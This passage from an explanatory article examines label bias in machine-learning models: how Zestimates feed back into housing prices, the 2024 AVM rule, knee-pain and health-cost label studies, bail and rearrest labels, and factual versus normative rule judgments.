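Feedback can also hide errors. Suppose buyers would normally pay $300,000 for a home, but Zillow estimates $280,000 and the seller accepts $285,000. The developer will record an error of $5,000 instead of $20,000. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) develops a theory in which algorithms underestimate their errors in this way and sellers then rely on them too much. In the extreme case, sale prices no longer depend on what buyers would otherwise have paid. The small effect on final prices in Fu and colleagues' data suggests the market was far from this extreme.

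Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales in the Philadelphia area and also found that prices responded to changes in Zestimates. Yu argues that relying on Zestimates might narrow racial disparities if they are less biased than the other information buyers and sellers use. For that to happen, the AVM must be fairer than the market it learned from, which is possible for individual sales but harder when a discount affects a whole neighbourhood.

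### The federal rule on AVMs

Six US agencies, including FHFA and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued a joint rule on AVMs in August 2024. It applies to institutions that use AVMs to value a borrower's main home for certain lending decisions or when packaging mortgages into securities. Under OCC's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), these institutions must have policies and control systems designed to:

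- make the estimates highly reliable
- stop people from manipulating the data
- keep conflicts of interest to a minimum
- test and review random samples of valuations
- obey the laws against discrimination

The first four standards come from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. The agencies added the standard on discrimination themselves, according to *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* by the National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body. The rule took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators And Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025).

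The standard on discrimination sets no limit on how much errors can differ between neighbourhoods and doesn't specify how to measure them. A lender could use the required random samples to check whether its AVM undervalues homes in minority neighbourhoods or makes larger errors there. Checking only against sale prices won't detect discrimination already present in those prices.

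## Replacing the human judgment with a different label

The developer of an AVM can often choose between sale prices and appraisals as labels. Hospitals, courts and online platforms have similar choices. Researchers can use these choices to measure how much of a gap between groups comes from the label. They train one model on each label, using the same people and inputs, and then select the same number of people with each model. Apart from chance, any difference between the two selections comes from the labels.

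This design needs no assumptions about error rates, unlike statistical corrections of a single set of labels. But it doesn't show which label is closer to the target, so researchers also need a reason to trust one label more than the other.

### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, and doctors use the grades when they decide on treatment. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could have causes outside the knee, or causes inside it that the grades don't measure.

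In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The patients were 45 to 79 years old and had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and checked it on 11,320 observations of 1,295 others.

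They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained among patients whose osteoarthritis was rated equally severe. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the gap and the network's scores for 43 percent. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 among patients with the same network score.

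The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of pain that the grades leave out. One possible reason is that the standard grading system comes from research in the 1950s on mostly white British patients. But the 9 percent figure is for the radiologists' own grades, so part of the improvement may come from using a network rather than from changing the label. A second network trained on the radiologists' grades would separate the two effects. The change of label was also incomplete, because the researchers trained the network to predict both pain and 19 features that radiologists look for.

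A network could also account for the whole gap without finding anything new in the knee, by recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting the average pain for that race. To rule this out, researchers have to check that the scores predict pain among patients of the same race.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* calls the study novel because the researchers built their model specifically to remedy a disparity. Most studies of health algorithms had looked for unfairness in existing ones.

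### Health costs and illness

The best-known study of a changed label examined a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems pick patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Cost is a record of the care a patient received rather than one judge's opinion, but that care depends on whether the patient could get to a doctor and what the doctor ordered, as well as on how ill they were.

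*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against its label, cost, would have revealed no problem. But among patients with the same high risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

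The researchers then trained three new models on the same inputs and looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Black share of the patients ranked highest |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 percent |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0 percent |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7 percent |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The chronic-conditions label may still understate Black patients' needs, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

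The larger effect that later accounts often quote, an increase from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a different exercise. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, for example, links the increase to replacing the cost label instead. The figures show how far the commercial algorithm was from treating equally sick people equally, but none of the three labels closed that gap.

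The algorithm's maker worked with the researchers on a label that combined illness and cost, and this cut their measure of the bias by 84 percent. However, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that the findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre.

A hospital may need only a small sample of patient records to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compared the same three labels using 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. Its method, AEquity, measures how easily a model can learn each group's data under each label. The paper reports that AEquity can identify the least biased label from a sample of this size. But a label can be easy to learn and still be wrong. If doctors missed the same illness in every Black patient, a model could learn that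 pattern perfectly. The study also used stored records, so it doesn't show how patients fared after a hospital changed its label.

### Defendants' conduct and judges' decisions

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model for bail decisions on what defendants did after their release instead of on judges' past decisions. In their New York City data, the main label was whether a released defendant failed to appear in court, the only risk that state law directed judges to consider.

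This label is missing for everyone whom a judge detained, the selective labels problem described earlier. Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of it by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar cases. Suppose that two judges each see 1,000 defendants:

- The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court.
- The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court.

The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and let the algorithm detain the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 50 of those 100 missed court, then 85 of the remaining 800 did too. The algorithm has released as many people as the strict judge, with 24 percent fewer missed appearances. This calculation uses only people whose conduct is on record, but it can test the algorithm only as a way to detain more people than the lenient judge did. It can't show whether the algorithm should have released someone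 that judge detained.

For that, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. In this simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. ("Crime" here is the paper's general term for misconduct, including missed court dates.)

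These gains don't come only from the label, because the algorithm is compared with judges, who are inconsistent, and even a model trained to copy them might have done better than they did. Judges may also care about things that the label leaves out, such as violence or racial inequality, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities and every category of crime at the same time.

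Training on an outcome label doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The New York algorithm that Arnold and colleagues trained to predict misconduct still favoured white defendants over equally risky Black defendants.

Judges can also override an algorithm that predicts outcomes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, so some judges apparently had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

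### Rearrest as a label for crime

Many risk tools predict whether police will arrest a person again. Suppose that 40 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants commit another crime, and that police arrest half of the Black offenders but only a quarter of the white ones. The rearrest rates are then 20 percent and 10 percent. A model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate Black defendants as twice as risky on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

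There is good evidence of such differences for some offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites survey data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. This implies that a Black user is about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested as a user of another race, though some of the difference could reflect how often or how publicly people use drugs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Other researchers used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that police ticketed the same amount of speeding at different rates in different neighbourhoods.

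Police usually discover drug and traffic offences by looking for them, whereas victims report many violent crimes, so the bias in arrests for violence may be quite different. A court that mainly worries about violence could train a model only on violent rearrests, but these are relatively rare, so the model would have few examples to learn from. The makers of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many American courts use, counted any new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

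### Testing the claim that models amplify a biased outcome

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a broader claim about such labels. They argue that any model that maximises accuracy on a biased outcome, such as rearrest, will be more biased than the data it learned from. Their main evidence is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, which they fitted to COMPAS data from Florida. In the data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be in the high-risk category. In the model's predictions, they were 2.66 times as likely. (The paper reports the inverse of these ratios, 0.48 and 0.37.)

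The paper's appendix shows that the label in this experiment was COMPAS's own score from 1 to 10, not rearrest. The researchers converted this score into high or low risk. Their model therefore learned to imitate COMPAS, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when a model learns from arrests.

The ratio can also change in this way when every label is correct. Suppose that 60 percent of people with many past arrests are truly high risk, compared with 20 percent of people with few, and that this is the same in groups A and B:

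| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Many past arrests | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Truly high risk | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Model's prediction is "high risk" | 25 percent | 50 percent |

The model picks the more likely answer for each person, so it puts everyone with many arrests in the high-risk category and nobody else. Members of B are 1.33 times as likely as members of A to be high risk, but twice as likely to be predicted high risk. As described earlier, yes-or-no decisions can have this effect even when the labels are unbiased. The effect can disappear with a different cutoff. For example, if the court treated anyone with at least a 10 percent chance as high risk, the model would put everyone in that category and the ratio would be 1.

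An ordinary logistic regression that includes group membership gives each group an average predicted probability equal to that group's rate of positive labels in the training data. So training on a biased label doesn't always make a model more biased than its data, although applying a cutoff to the probabilities can.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite an earlier study of mortgage applications from 2019, in which a model increased racial bias by over 13 percent. The model's labels were lenders' decisions to approve or deny, and a model that predicts the more likely decision could exaggerate a gap in those decisions for the same reason.

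Their other main argument is that making a model fairer needn't make it worse at predicting crime, because its apparent errors are errors in predicting a biased label. This is sound in principle, as Blum and Stangl's result shows. The paper's own test used follow-up data on rearrests, with results for 1,244 people. One model, adjusted to put equal shares of Black people and others in the low-risk category, put about 98 percent of both groups there. That included 421 people whom police later rearrested, compared with 231 under the ordinary model.

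That model could still be accurate about violent crime, which is what Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think courts should care about. But if few people commit violent crimes, calling everyone low risk would be right about most people without any model, and it wouldn't help a judge decide whom to detain.

A second adjusted model, which aimed for equal error rates, better supports their argument. Among people who were not rearrested, the ordinary model wrongly put 27 percent of Black people and 10 percent of others in the high-risk category. The adjusted model reduced these figures to 8 and 3 percent. Even judged by rearrest, the biased label, it classified almost as many people correctly as the ordinary model, 944 compared with 952.

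### Facts and judgments about rules

An organisation that enforces rules might try to avoid biased judgments by asking people only about facts. A school could ask whether an outfit shows a lot of skin, then let a computer apply the dress code. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly if someone broke the rule.

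The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. For each rule, they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts, and 20 people labeled each item in each of two ways. Some people, without seeing the rule, marked which features were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person marked at least one. Others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it.

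The factual answers produced more violations, although the two methods should logically agree. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 37.8 percent of the meals, the two groups of labellers gave significantly different answers.

The researchers ruled out several explanations. The difference remained when they told the people answering factual questions the purpose of their answers, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. It didn't depend on whether people judged the violation before or after the features, or on whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

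Their preferred explanation is that people give others the benefit of the doubt when judging whether they broke a rule. Wrongly finding a violation can harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes a picture. Suppose a dress code bans short skirts, and a labeller thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a skirt counts as short. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the labeller should find a violation. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the labeller should find one only when the chance is above two-thirds, so 60 percent is not enough.

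The way the researchers combined the factual answers may also contribute. If someone has a 20 percent chance of ticking each of three doubtful features, and the three answers are independent, the chance of at least one tick is 49 percent. A person judging the whole item might make only one borderline decision. Balagopalan and colleagues found that labellers who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, which suggests that combining the answers explains only part of the difference. But these labellers chose features to justify their judgment, so those who had found no violation had little reason to tick any.

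Models trained on the factual answers learned the higher rate of violations. Measured against people's direct judgments, they were less accurate than models trained on those judgments and more often reported violations that people didn't see. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20 to 40 percent random errors to the labels or throwing away 50 to 95 percent of the data.

Most of this extra harshness isn't label bias as defined here, because it doesn't favour a group. In a preliminary check on the comments, the model trained on factual answers predicted violations more often than the other model, by 13.5 percentage points for comments mentioning men and 14.6 points for comments mentioning women. In other settings, people might give the benefit of the doubt more readily to some groups than to others. Factual labels could then reduce that bias while making the model harsher on everyone.

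### The price of a better label

Good labels can be expensive. Balagopalan and colleagues needed 40,000 answers for each rule and type of question, whereas many large data sets have only a few labels per item. If half of all people would call an outfit a violation, the share among 20 labellers is typically off by about 11 percentage points, and the share among three by about 29. The researchers recommend collecting new judgments under conditions designed to limit bias, even though this costs much more than reusing old decisions. They also want developers to disclose which question the labellers answered.

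Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the better label for a small group if it would cost too much to collect for everyone. A hospital could examine a few hundred randomly chosen patients, including people who rarely see a doctor. That might be too few to train a model, but enough to compare a model that predicts cost with one that predicts illness, or to decide which inputs to leave out. If the true label can't be obtained, they recommend running simulations like their simulation of reoffending, described earlier.

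Even direct measurements can be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, which has led to systematic racial bias in the readings. A hospital that used these readings as labels instead of doctors' opinions would replace the doctors' bias with the device's.
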